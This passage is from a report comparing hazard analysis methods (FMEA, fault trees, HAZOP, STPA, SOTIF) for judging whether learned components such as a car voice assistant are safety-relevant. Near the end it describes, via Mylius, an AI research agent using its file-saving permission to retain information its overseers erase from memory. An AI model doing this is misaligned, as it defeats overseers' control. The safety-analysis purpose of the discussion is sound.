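
| | "Headlamps off" from the assistant | "Headlamps on" from the assistant |
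|---|---|---|
| Not given | No hazard identified | The driver asks for light on a dark road and the assistant sends nothing |
| Given | The assistant sends it while the car is moving in the dark | No hazard identified |
| Wrong timing or order | The assistant sends it late, after the car has reached a dark road | The assistant sends it several seconds after the driver asks |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable to a single message | Not applicable to a single message |

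"No hazard identified" applies only to the hazard defined above. If analysts added a second hazard, "the car dazzles other road users", they would have to reconsider both entries.

Duration does matter for the lamp controller, which keeps the headlamps off after it receives the message. If they are still off when the car leaves the car park for a dark road, the controller has applied a command for too long. Analysts who overlooked the car-park problem when examining the assistant can therefore still find it by examining the lamp controller.

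Each entry must state the context that makes the command unsafe. In the dissertation, Thomas finds these contexts systematically by listing the relevant conditions and examining every combination. For "headlamps off", the conditions might be whether the car is moving, whether it is dark and whether the driver asked for the lamps to go off, which give eight combinations. The command creates the hazard in the two where the car is moving in the dark, one with a request from the driver and one without. A more accurate assistant would make the unrequested case less frequent, but not the requested one.

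Leveson and Thomas say that their four categories of unsafe command are "provably complete", but that claim does not cover the contexts in which a command is unsafe. An analyst who forgot to include darkness as a condition could fill in every cell of the table and still find nothing wrong with turning off the headlamps.

In STPA, analysts also keep an unsafe command in the table even if a safeguard exists. "Headlamps off" therefore stays in the table even though the driver has a hand switch. This rule would have been useful for the Boeing 737 MAX, whose hazard rating relied on pilots responding correctly. However, analysts who follow it may record many dangers that existing safeguards already handle well.

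In the final step, analysts write scenarios that explain how an unsafe command could arise, or how a safe command could still end badly. A few examples for the assistant are:

- The driver says "good night" on the phone, and the assistant sends "headlamps off".
- A driver says "headlamps off, no, on". The assistant sends both commands in the right order, but the network delivers "on" before "off".
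- A child is asleep in the back, and the driver says "turn off all the lights", meaning the ones inside. The assistant's specification says that this phrase covers every lamp, so it sends "cabin lamps off" and "headlamps off". The controller obeys both commands, as its own specification requires, and the car continues along an unlit road.

In the last scenario, the microphone, the trained model, the network, the controller and the lamps all meet their specifications, so testing each part against its specification would find no failure. The specifications are inadequate because none requires the headlamps to stay on while the car is moving in the dark.

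Analysts can turn each unsafe command into a requirement by reversing it, such as "the assistant must not send 'headlamps off' while the car is moving in the dark". If the assistant doesn't receive the car's speed and the light level, engineers would have to supply that data or assign the requirement to another component. They can identify this problem before anyone has trained the model.

The scenarios are the least structured part of the method. A later tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help new users who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. For a learned component, analysts can always add another scenario by imagining a new phrase or accent. A single believable scenario is enough to show that the assistant can contribute to harm, so they can classify it without a complete list.

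Thomas's dissertation suggests using STPA to check existing safety labels and applies it to the valves that close off the steam lines in a US version of the EPR, a type of nuclear power plant. Designers had classified one controller as non-safety-related, but Thomas found that it could delay a valve's closing by giving operators false information or responding unexpectedly to their commands. The study was small, relied on public documents and did not examine the modules' inner workings. It shows a possible path from the controller to a hazard but does not estimate how likely that path is.

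### When the system model leaves out a connection

An engineer can test how much each method depends on its description of the car by deleting the link between the assistant and the headlamps. Suppose the diagram shows the assistant connected only to the media player and the cabin lamps, because somebody drew it before the headlamp command existed. In FMEA, the worst effect on the worksheet becomes an unwanted song or a dark cabin. The assistant drops out of the fault tree. A HAZOP team can still ask about the wrong lamp going off, but will probably think only of cabin lamps. In STPA, the analysts have no headlamp command to examine. All four analyses would then support treating the assistant as a convenience feature with no bearing on safety, even if everyone followed the procedures perfectly.

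Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence when the analysts worked from the same diagram. A better check is to compare the diagram with the car. The lamp controller's software must contain a list of the messages it accepts, and the network design should show which units can send them. An engineer who traced the "headlamps off" message back to its senders would find the assistant in a few minutes, without knowing anything about its training. But this check would not reveal the assistant's influence on people.

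Given an accurate diagram, all four methods can identify the assistant as safety-relevant, but they differ more in the reasons they reveal. FMEA most naturally leads analysts to consider wrong outputs, whereas STPA leads them to ask about correct outputs in dangerous situations. Leveson and Thomas, who both helped develop and promote STPA, report that it found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison they knew of. But they acknowledge that an STPA control structure does not usually show physical relationships, such as two parts being close enough for a fire to spread between them. An FMEA of the hardware would therefore be more likely than STPA to reveal that the assistant's processor could overheat and damage the headlamp wiring.

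None of the methods determines how much care the assistant needs. An STPA analyst looking for worst cases could find a way for much of the car, even the radio, to cause harm. Engineers still need a rating such as an ASIL to separate parts like the radio from parts like the headlamps, and FMEA and fault trees can help when engineers have reliable failure data. For a new learned component, they usually have the list of commands long before they have that data.

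| Method | Starting point | The component counts as safety-relevant if | What analysts must know beforehand | What they typically miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each part and its functions | One of its failures has a severe effect | Where its outputs go and what they do there | Combinations of failures; harm from parts that work as specified |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | It appears in a minimal cut set | Which event to study and what can command the parts involved | Causes nobody thought of, especially normal use |
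| HAZOP | Each intended behaviour | A deviation has a dangerous consequence | A fairly detailed design and its intentions | Intentions that are themselves dangerous |
| STPA | Losses and hazards | It can contribute to an unsafe command, or to a safe one going wrong | Who or what controls each part, and in which situations | Physical effects such as fire; how likely a scenario is |

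## Which methods find more hazards, and do analysts agree?

Researchers have applied several of the methods to the same system to see whether the differences between them matter in practice. They rarely had a list of the system's real hazards to check the results against, so most of the studies measure how much analysts wrote down with each method, which is only a rough guide to how much danger they uncovered.

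### An experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. Three groups of seven students used each method once, on a different system each time (a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system). Because the groups rotated, no method always had the easiest system or the strongest group. The students had two hours of training and two hours of analysis for each method, and did not know which hypotheses the researchers were testing.

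Each group produced a list of software safety requirements. The researchers calculated what share of the reported requirements came from each method. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as those dealing with a missing input or a wrong output, and counted how many types each method covered.

| Average result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
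| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant for every pair of methods (p = 0.001 for STPA against fault trees, 0.021 for STPA against FMEA, and 0.044 for FMEA against fault trees). A p-value of 0.021 means that if two methods were equally effective, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 2% of the time. STPA also took significantly longer than fault trees (p = 0.002) and FMEA (p = 0.006), but the six-minute difference between fault trees and FMEA could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.292).

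Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call STPA less efficient, but they measured efficiency by time alone. Per hour of work, the groups using STPA produced about 23% of all the requirements, slightly more than the 21% with FMEA, compared with 16% for fault trees.

The significance tests for effectiveness use only nine lists, three for each method, because each group merged its members' findings. One unusually diligent group could have changed the result. The three average shares also add up to exactly 100%. That would happen if no two groups found the same requirement, or if the researchers counted a requirement again each time it appeared on another list. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would mean that the shares reflect only the relative lengths of the lists.

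A longer list of requirements may not cover more real hazards. One analyst might write that the voice assistant must not turn off the headlamps on a dark road, while another writes separate requirements for rain, fog and tunnels, even though the same change to the lamp controller would satisfy both. Some requirements may also guard against things that cannot happen. Suppose a system has 20 real hazards, and one group writes 30 requirements that cover 8 of them while another writes 15 that cover 12. The first group would have twice the second's share of the requirements, despite covering fewer hazards.

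Counting types of requirement avoids some of this problem. However, the researchers based their types partly on a list of control flaws from Leveson's book on the theory behind STPA. STPA therefore directed the students who used it towards some of the types the researchers later counted.

### FMEA and STPA on a collision avoidance system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) report in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons that favoured it over methods such as FMEA. They compared the two methods on a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA. Beer then applied FMEA using the same documents, without looking at Sulaman's results, and spent roughly the same amount of time.

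Beer found 21 hazards with FMEA, and Sulaman found 22 with STPA. Thirteen of Beer's hazards matched 11 of Sulaman's, because two of Sulaman's each corresponded to two of Beer's. Eight hazards were therefore found only with FMEA and 11 only with STPA. The STPA-only count is 9 in the paper's text, apparently from subtracting 13 from 22. The combined list has 30 hazards, of which the STPA analysis missed 27% and the FMEA missed 37%.

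Each analysis missed something important that the other included. Sulaman's included the car braking unnecessarily because of a false collision signal, while Beer's included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had one of the highest risk scores on his worksheet. This is hard to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's later statement that, in every comparison they knew of, STPA had found everything the older methods found.

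However, each method had only one analyst, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person using it. Beer might have found the same hazards with STPA. Sulaman also matched the two lists first, knowing which was his own, although Beer reviewed the result. Neither analyst classified any hazard as human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but it does warn a driver and wait for a response, so this looks more like a gap in both analyses.

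In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which analysts take each function a system should perform and ask what would happen if it went wrong. They compared the steps of each method, its treatment of interactions and the requirements it can generate, and concluded that STPA was the better choice for groups of interacting systems that rely heavily on software. This is useful evidence about which method suits such systems, but it is not a test of either method against known hazards.

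### Evidence from nuclear plants

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation for the electricity industry, assessed six methods for analysing digital control systems on comprehensiveness, practicality and cost-effectiveness. Turner, Wheeler and colleagues list the methods in *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*: fault trees, HAZOP, STPA, FMEA starting from functions, FMEA starting from components, and purpose graph analysis, which maps how a system's measurements and processes relate to its goals.

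Turner and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories then considered how well the same methods would handle cyber-attacks, and found gaps in most of them. For example, HAZOP does not cover the combined effects of several failures, and checking every command with STPA is tedious in a complex system. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) reports that the EPRI-sponsored research found no single method adequate for digital hazards.

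Sandia therefore developed a combined method in which analysts use STPA to identify unsafe commands, then add them to a fault tree. Williams and Clark demonstrated it on an invented system that supplies water to two steam generators. The number of cut sets, or combinations of events that would stop the supply, rose from 36 to 256.

The sevenfold increase probably overstates the improvement. The supply is lost only if both generators lose their water, so each combination pairs one cause from each generator. If each generator originally had 6 ways to lose its water, there would be 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. Adding 10 unsafe commands for each generator would give 16 × 16 = 256. The published breakdown fits this pattern exactly, with 36 combinations involving only hardware, 120 mixing hardware and commands, and 100 involving only commands.

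A more useful result for classification was that 8 of the 18 digital components appeared in none of the combinations, so engineers could concentrate on the other 10. The system was invented, so there is no operating history to check whether those 8 components were harmless. EPRI (2022) has since adopted STPA as part of this combined approach, calling it "an efficient and proven method" and citing its own workshops and experiments.

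Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applied STPA to a backup system that keeps spent fuel covered with water at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, and compared the results with the plant's existing risk model. The plant's FMEA listed 40 failure modes in 27 components, and the risk model also included four operator errors. Koivisto could identify all the failure modes with STPA and found similar operator errors, described in more detail.

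Koivisto nevertheless concluded that the benefits did not justify adding STPA to the plant's risk assessment. STPA took extra time and provided no way to rank the many scenarios it produced, and FMEA was probably more effective for single component failures. The system was simple and operated mostly by hand, so STPA had little chance to reveal software problems. The paper describes no precautions to keep the existing model from influencing the new analysis, which makes the perfect match less impressive. The study began as a master's thesis funded by Fortum, the plant's owner.

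None of the three studies (the Stuttgart experiment, the collision avoidance study and the Loviisa study) tested a method against accidents that later happened. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing STPA against real problems. In seminars and workshops attended by 59 staff of the US nuclear regulator, participants used STPA to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. But an STPA expert guided them, and Thomas had helped develop the method. No comparison group looked for the same flaws with FMEA or HAZOP, so some of the improvement may have come from fresh reviewers.

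Regulators have also been cautious about the older methods. NRC staff identified six versions of FMEA for software and found no sound technical basis for requiring any of them. In *Hazard Analysis*, written for the same agency, Rebstock (2022) expects modern methods such as STPA to reveal problems that would otherwise stay hidden. But he warns that nobody can guarantee analysts have asked every necessary question, and he found few published criteria for judging whether a finished analysis is good enough.

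### Comparing predictions with what people did

Researchers have used a stronger kind of test in human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to make mistakes. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes two large studies, one international and one in the US. Analysts predicted how control-room crews would perform in simulated nuclear accidents, and researchers compared the predictions with what the crews did. In the US study, several teams of analysts used each method, which helped the researchers separate the method's effect from the analysts'.

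Ujita (2024), in *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, reports that the HRA methods gave significantly different results and that the level of analysis depended largely on the analysts' knowledge and experience. If the same is true of hazard analysis, anyone comparing methods with only one analyst for each could easily mistake a better analyst for a better method.

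Researchers could test hazard analysis in a similar way. They could give several teams the original design of a product that later caused an accident, without telling them about it, and see which teams identify the causes of the accident. They would need to include harmless products too, because otherwise a team that called every component dangerous would get a perfect score.

### Do experts give the same rating?

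Analysts also have to rate the hazardous events they find. Khastgir and colleagues asked 12 people with experience of car safety assessments to rate two events involving a small self-driving pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one event the pod hit a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked unintentionally. The experts worked in three groups of four for four 25-minute rounds, and some changed groups after the first and third rounds. For the last two rounds, the researchers gave the experts rules for choosing the severity and controllability classes.

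| Round | Rules provided | Pod hits someone | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different ratings | Three different ratings |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, two groups rated the collision ASIL C, while the third decided that ordinary quality management was enough. All three groups had the same description of the pod and the same ASIL table.

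The three groups also agreed only partly on unintentional braking in the last round. All of them arrived at ASIL A, but two had chosen S1 for severity and the third had chosen S2. The researchers had provided no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, the highest class. For the collision, however, exposure ratings varied more than those for severity or controllability.

Some of the disagreement probably came from the task. The pod had no steering wheel or pedals, so the experts had to decide what "controllability" meant when the occupants could do little except press an emergency stop button. The experts also had limited information about the events. But engineers rating a new product early in its development often have to make similar assumptions.

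### Experts and ordinary drivers in a simulator

Controllability is especially hard to judge from a description, so car makers sometimes test it with drivers. An industry code of practice allows them to support a C2 rating with a test of 20 ordinary drivers if all 20 pass. If only 85% of drivers could cope with the fault, the chance of all 20 passing would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. If 90% could cope, which is the threshold for C2, the chance would be about 12%. A perfect result is therefore good evidence that more than 85% can cope, but weaker evidence for 90%. About 300 drivers would all have to pass to show with similar confidence that 99% can cope, which is the threshold for C1.

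Such tests become impractical when engineers have many situations to assess, and the code also allows them to ask experts. *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* (Galaske, Farid and Bengler) tested whether experts agree more closely than other people. In the study, 19 BMW employees who had worked on controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance used the same driving simulator. In some situations a fault pulled the steering to the right, and in others the driver had to take over and brake for an obstacle. Everyone rated four situations, then rated the same four again.

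The spread of ratings differed significantly between the groups in only one of the eight situations. The experts' median rating was more serious in all eight, but significantly so in only three. Repeating a situation affected both groups to a similar degree. Galaske and colleagues concluded that reviews of this kind could not use fewer people just because they were experts.

The study measured agreement rather than accuracy because nobody knew the correct rating for each situation. The experts' more severe ratings could reflect a better understanding of the danger or professional caution. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* (2015) describes a similar comparison of 15 experts and 49 ordinary participants in seven scenarios of partially automated driving. It also covered how confident the participants were in their judgements and how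 consistent the experts were when they repeated a rating. Both matter because a car maker may have only one or two experts available, and a confident expert can easily persuade the rest of a team.

### What one class can change

A one-class disagreement matters most at the boundary between QM and ASIL A. Of the 36 possible combinations of classes, 8 add up to 6, the highest total for QM, and 8 add up to 7, the total for ASIL A. Changing one factor by one class can therefore move an event across the boundary in 16 of the 36 combinations.

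The loud song in the voice assistant example was one point short of ASIL A. If another analyst thought that 2% of drivers would be startled enough to have an accident, the controllability rating would rise from C1 to C2, and the media player would need a safety goal. Higher up the scale, a similar disagreement changes how strict development must be, but the component still counts as safety-relevant.

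A component takes the highest rating of any event it can cause, so the boundary matters less if one of those events is much worse than the others. Once engineers know that the assistant can turn off the headlamps on an unlit road, they don't need to agree on how to rate the song. Disagreement matters most when a component's worst known event is close to the boundary, as is probably the case for many convenience features.

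### Can teams reduce the disagreement?

More detailed rules may reduce disagreement between analysts, but Khastgir and colleagues' results are mixed. The groups rated the same two events in every round, so their agreement in the last round may have come from repeated discussion. Controllability ratings became more varied after the researchers introduced the rules. The experts filled gaps in the rules with their own assumptions, for example about the type of collision. Two of the three groups still thought the rules made the process more objective. The researchers planned to add context and worked examples.

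Rules can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer. For one combination of short distance and little time before impact, the rules rated a pod travelling below 11 km/h as harder to control than one travelling at 11 to 16 km/h. The researchers had told the experts not to question the rules, and planned to examine the rules' validity later.

Group discussion is another common remedy. Between the first two rounds of the workshop, when some experts changed groups but had no rules, the ratings for unintentional braking moved closer together while those for the collision moved further apart. Thomas and colleagues were more optimistic. They found that small teams with varied backgrounds could get consistent results from STPA, but noted that the results depended on the team's competence and that the regulator's staff did not yet understand well what determined the quality of an analysis.

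A company could instead ask separate teams to rate the same component and use the highest rating. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of rating a safety-relevant component QM and a 20% chance of giving a harmless one an ASIL. If three teams make mistakes independently, the chance that all three miss the safety-relevant component falls to 0.8%, but the chance that at least one flags the harmless component rises to 49%. Real teams would share some mistakes, especially if they worked from the same faulty diagram. Khastgir and colleagues considered even a second team impractical for car makers because of the time and staff required.

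A second analyst may be more useful applying a different method than repeating the first one. In the collision avoidance study, each analyst found hazards that the other had missed, although two people using the same method might have done so too. A low-effort version would be for one engineer to apply STPA to the whole car while another applied FMEA to the assistant's hardware and outputs, with neither seeing the other's results until the end.

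### How far to prefer one method

The evidence modestly supports choosing STPA when the main concern is software or interactions between working parts. FMEA remains well suited to single component failures, and the evidence does not justify abandoning it. The evidence on HAZOP is mostly expert assessments of its strengths and limits. Engineers choosing a method should probably also give considerable weight to who will do the analysis, because none of the comparisons shows that a better method can make up for an inexperienced analyst.

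These conclusions are less secure for learned components. The students analysed conventional controllers, and the Loviisa system was largely manual. Sulaman and Beer's collision avoidance system used a camera and radar, but they assumed simple object detection and did not examine how a trained model might misread a scene. Khastgir and colleagues' pod drove itself, but the experts rated what would happen if it hit someone or braked, and did not have to identify what in its software could cause either.

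## Do the methods still work when failures cannot be listed in advance?

Every method described so far requires analysts to list failure modes, causes, deviations or unsafe commands before anything has gone wrong. This looked manageable in the voice assistant example because the assistant chooses from a fixed set of commands, so engineers could list its outputs without understanding its internal workings. The outputs of many other learned components are harder to list.

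### Assumptions that learned components break

FMEA and fault trees need a finite list of ways to fail. The voice assistant had such a list, with 40 failure modes, although each could have any number of causes. If the car maker replaces the assistant with a language model, a learned component that reads and writes ordinary text, neither the causes nor the outputs can be listed. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but even the sensible ones are too many for anyone to read.

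The methods also need a standard for what counts as a failure. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) point out that HAZOP rests on the assumption that a problem can arise only from a deviation from the design intent. That assumption is false when an assistant correctly obeys a dangerous request. A learned component may also have no agreed design intent. If a driver on a dark road mutters "kill the lights" while a passenger is reading, two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether "headlamps off" is the wrong output.

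Analysts who calculate the probability of a fault tree's top event usually assume that its causes are independent and that they know roughly how often each one occurs. Suppose the assistant misunderstands 1% of requests. If its mistakes were independent, it would misunderstand both a request and the driver's attempt to undo it once in 10,000 times. But if the driver's heavy cold caused the first mistake, it can also cause the second. If the assistant misunderstands half of the attempts to undo a mistake, it will misunderstand both requests once in 200 times, 50 times as often. A second learned component trained on the same recordings would probably make many of the same mistakes, so it would be a poor backup.

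Finally, the methods assume that a part behaves the same way until somebody changes it, and that engineers can tell what a change will affect. Developers who retrain the assistant to handle one phrase alter values that also determine its response to other phrases. New instructions can also have a large effect on a model, even without retraining. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, had nine language models rate hazardous events from real car projects. When asked to write out their reasoning before answering, the models wrongly rated 41.0% of the events that needed an ASIL as QM, up from 14.9%. Developers often use this technique to improve a model's answers, so they probably would not expect it to nearly triple the rate of such a serious mistake.

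### Failures that other tests did not reveal

*SafetyALFRED* (2026) describes tests of language models that can also interpret images. The researchers asked the models about hazards in a scene and had them plan tasks for an agent in a simulated home. They then reviewed 162 responses by hand to find out what had gone wrong. Most often, a model had correctly identified a hazard when questioned but did not act on it when carrying out the task. The next most common problem was missing the hazard in both tests, mainly when the model had to work from images without an accurate description of the scene.

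A developer who relied on the questions would have correctly concluded that the model could recognise the hazard, but might have wrongly assumed that it would act on that knowledge. The 162 responses do not show how often the models fail in general, and the researchers did not record what the models' developers had expected. But the result is a clear reason not to use one kind of test to predict another kind of behaviour, even when both concern the same hazard.

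In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA and applied it to its own design. In an early trial, the tool appeared to identify all the risks they were looking for once they gave it fuller instructions. When they repeated the trial with fixed settings, the improvement disappeared, and the version without special instructions identified the most risks.

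### Judging a component by its worst output

Engineers may not need to predict any of these failures to decide whether a component is safety-relevant. They can list what the component is physically able to do and assume that, whatever the cause, it will do the most harmful of those things at the worst moment.

For the original voice assistant, this is quick. It has 20 commands, and the car can be moving or stationary, in the dark or in light, so an engineer has 80 combinations to check. "Headlamps off" while moving in the dark can clearly lead to harm, so the assistant is safety-relevant. The engineer can conclude this without knowing its accuracy score, its training recordings or the phrase "good night". A more careful engineer would also check sequences, since an assistant that repeatedly switched the headlamps on and off could dazzle or confuse other drivers. Pairs of commands give 20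 × 20 × 4 = 1,600 combinations, which a simple program could list and an engineer could sort by the equipment they affect.

Parts of the usual methods already work without a list of failures. Mylius (2025) explains in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that STPA analysts list unsafe commands before asking what might cause them or whether a safeguard exists. HARA and the US military standard's control categories also leave out the probability that the component will fail.

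The list should include everything the component can physically do, which may be more than its specification permits. Many cars use a network called CAN, whose original message format allows just over 2,000 identifiers. If nothing filters the assistant's messages, a faulty or hijacked assistant could imitate another unit, such as the light sensor. The engineer would then have to start from the messages the network accepts instead of the 20 commands in the design.

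This approach would have identified the danger in the Lynk & Co car and the South Korean robot, and it can also work for a component that doesn't itself command anything dangerous. Ford's gaze monitor doesn't control the car's movement, but its worst output is a report that a distracted driver is watching the road. An engineer who considered that output would have had to ask what else would protect people when the car is travelling at 70 mph.

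Assuming the worst output makes many components count as safety-relevant, even the radio, so engineers still need a rating such as an ASIL to rank them. Accuracy also has no effect on the result, so an assistant that is right 99.999% of the time is classified the same way as one that is right 99% of the time. Engineers usually have to make this decision before anyone has reliable evidence of either figure, which is a reason to leave accuracy out, even though doing so may seem unfair to a company that has spent years improving its model.

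### When the worst output is hard to find

Suppose an update lets the assistant answer questions about the car in its own words. At worst, it might now tell the driver that a red brake warning can wait until the next service. An engineer can still assume the worst output, but this no longer distinguishes one product from another, because almost anything that writes free text could write something dangerous to somebody. One way to make the exercise useful again is to group the outputs by what they might lead a person to do, such as keep driving, stop in a live lane or open a hot radiator. But the engineer has to think of the groups, and the design doesn't provide a complete list.

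The harm also depends on whether the driver believes the sentence and what the driver can then do. In medicine, for example, the Radiation Planning Assistant outlines a patient's organs on a scan and produces a radiotherapy plan, which hospital staff must check before treatment. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, looked for new risks in this process. The three they rated highest all concerned staff, who might skip a check because they thought the software had done it, assume that a colleague would do it, or work in a clinic where nobody was assigned to check the outlines. A list of the software's outputs would include a bad treatment plan, but it would not show whether anyone would stop that plan from reaching a patient.

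An engineer could deal with this by treating a component as if it had the authority of everyone who routinely acts on its advice. The Radiation Planning Assistant would then count as able to deliver radiation, although it is not connected to the machine that does so. This seems right for software whose users have little time or ability to check its advice, but it would be excessive for a weather app that people consult before sailing.

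Combinations with other automated parts are difficult for a different reason. If the assistant can control the car's cabin lamps but not its headlamps, its worst command seems to be turning the cabin lamps up to full brightness at night. But if the light sensor sits behind the windscreen, it might register the bright cabin as daylight, and the lamp controller would turn off the headlamps. The assistant can therefore affect the headlamps through a path that the network diagram does not show. An engineer who considers each component's commands separately will probably miss it, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check by hand. With ten components that can each send 20 commands, there are 18,000 ways to combine commands from two components and 960,000 from three.

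A permission can also have an unexpected second use. Mylius considers an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. Its overseers regularly erase its memory so that it cannot carry information from one task to the next, but it has permission to save files. The agent could use those files to keep the information that the overseers meant to erase, a use most people would not think of when they read "can save files" on a list of permissions.

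Updates weaken the argument further because they can change the list. Developers can give a language model tools, which are functions it can call in other software, often without retraining it. Suppose a car maker lets the assistant start the engine remotely to warm the cabin before the driver gets in. If the car is in an attached garage, the assistant can now fill a house with carbon monoxide, as a keyless car accidentally left running can. The engineers' original answer was correct for the component they examined, but it does not cover the new tool. They would need to repeat the exercise whenever the assistant gains a tool or another unit changes how it responds to an existing command. If the model has a general-purpose tool, such as one that can run any program, no useful list exists.

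Judging relevance from authority alone therefore works well for a component with fixed commands, known connections and little influence on people. As those conditions disappear, engineers again have to imagine particular situations, which they had hoped to avoid.

### SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for cars on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. These occur when a function works as built but its specification or performance is not good enough, or when someone misuses it in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. The standard groups driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

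| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: The driver of a parked car asks for the cabin lamps, and they come on | Area 2: Engineers know that "turn off all the lights" also turns off the headlamps |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: A driver has an accent that nobody tested, and the assistant understands it | Area 3: A driver ends a phone call with "good night", and the headlamps go off |

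Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. For area 2, they change the design or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. For area 3, they search for scenarios they have not thought of, using simulation, varied road tests and reports from cars in service. Each discovery moves a scenario into area 2, where they can deal with it. The standard requires developers to have good reason to believe the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they do not have to show that area 3 is empty.

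To guide the search, engineers look for triggering conditions. These are features of a scenario that expose a weakness in the system and start a harmful reaction, such as low sun shining into a camera. "Good night" is a triggering condition that exposes poor performance, because the assistant misinterprets what the driver means. "Turn off all the lights" exposes a poor specification, because the assistant interprets the command correctly but has no instruction to refuse it.

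Under SOTIF, engineers therefore no longer assume that every hazard comes from a malfunction, and they have a reason to keep looking after their first analysis. But SOTIF does not settle whether a component is safety-relevant. A team that regards the assistant as a media control would have no reason to search for phrases that affect the headlamps. How a scenario is classified also depends on who knows about it. Ford's engineers knew that BlueCruise would not slow down for stationary vehicles at high speed, so this scenario was in area 2 for them, but the owner's manual left drivers unaware of it.

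ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard.) It builds on ISO 26262 and SOTIF, and adds guidance on matters that neither covers in detail. Developers who follow it turn a safety requirement for the car into measurable requirements for the learned component. They set requirements for what the training and test data should contain, and check how people collected and labelled it. They also argue from evidence that the component is safe enough, then monitor the component in use and reconsider the argument when they retrain it.

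For the voice assistant, developers might require recordings of people talking on the phone at motorway speeds, which could reveal the "good night" problem. They would do this only if the assistant already had a safety requirement. ISO/PAS 8800 is guidance for learned components that matter for safety, so developers would probably never apply it to a component that engineers had rated QM by mistake.

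### Adapting HAZOP and STPA

Some researchers have extended the older methods to cover how developers build a learned component. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. They classified 29 as modelling only the finished system in operation and two as also modelling its development. They argue that modelling only operation leaves out important causes, because a failure may originate in the data, the training process or the structure of the model.

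The layered HAZOP from 2022 divides a system into three levels: the complete system, the development of the learned component, and the component's inner workings. In its case study, an underwater vehicle uses a trained model to find a dock in camera images. At the top level, the analysts combined the guide word "no" with "action" and identified an erratic path as a hazard. One possible cause was a lack of camera data, and one remedy was a separate guidance system that used sound. At the middle level, they considered that people might label training images wrongly, and at the lowest level, that settings inside the model might be unsuitable. They also added guide words such as "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered.

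Qi and colleagues introduced DeepSTPA, which makes a similar change to STPA, in their 2023 review. They applied it to an automatic emergency brake that learns by trial and error in simulation, earning a numerical reward for good decisions. They found with ordinary STPA that the component might fail to send the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA let them trace this failure to possible developer mistakes, such as a reward that left out one of the goals, and to technical weaknesses, such as a layer that discarded too much detail from its input.

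The ordinary result was already enough to decide relevance. A component that can fail to brake a car is safety-relevant, whether the cause is a badly designed reward or a dirty lens. The extra layers help developers prevent the failure once they know it matters. Qi, Conmy and colleagues come close to saying this about their own method when they suggest stopping before the lowest level if analysts have found and dealt with all the hazards at higher levels.

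Neither case study shows how many more real hazards the adapted methods find. Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA "partial", but this was their own judgement of a method they had developed. They also rated DeepSTPA higher in cost and difficulty. The layered HAZOP study makes no measured comparison, and the probabilities in its model of how problems spread between levels are only illustrative.

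Other researchers kept the original methods and applied them to more of the people and software around the model. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (*Beyond the ML Model*, 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image systems. They examined how a company prepares training data, how it combines the model with filters in a product, and how a film-maker uses the result. To learn how these steps work in practice, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such systems. Each analysis took one researcher 10 to 12 hours.

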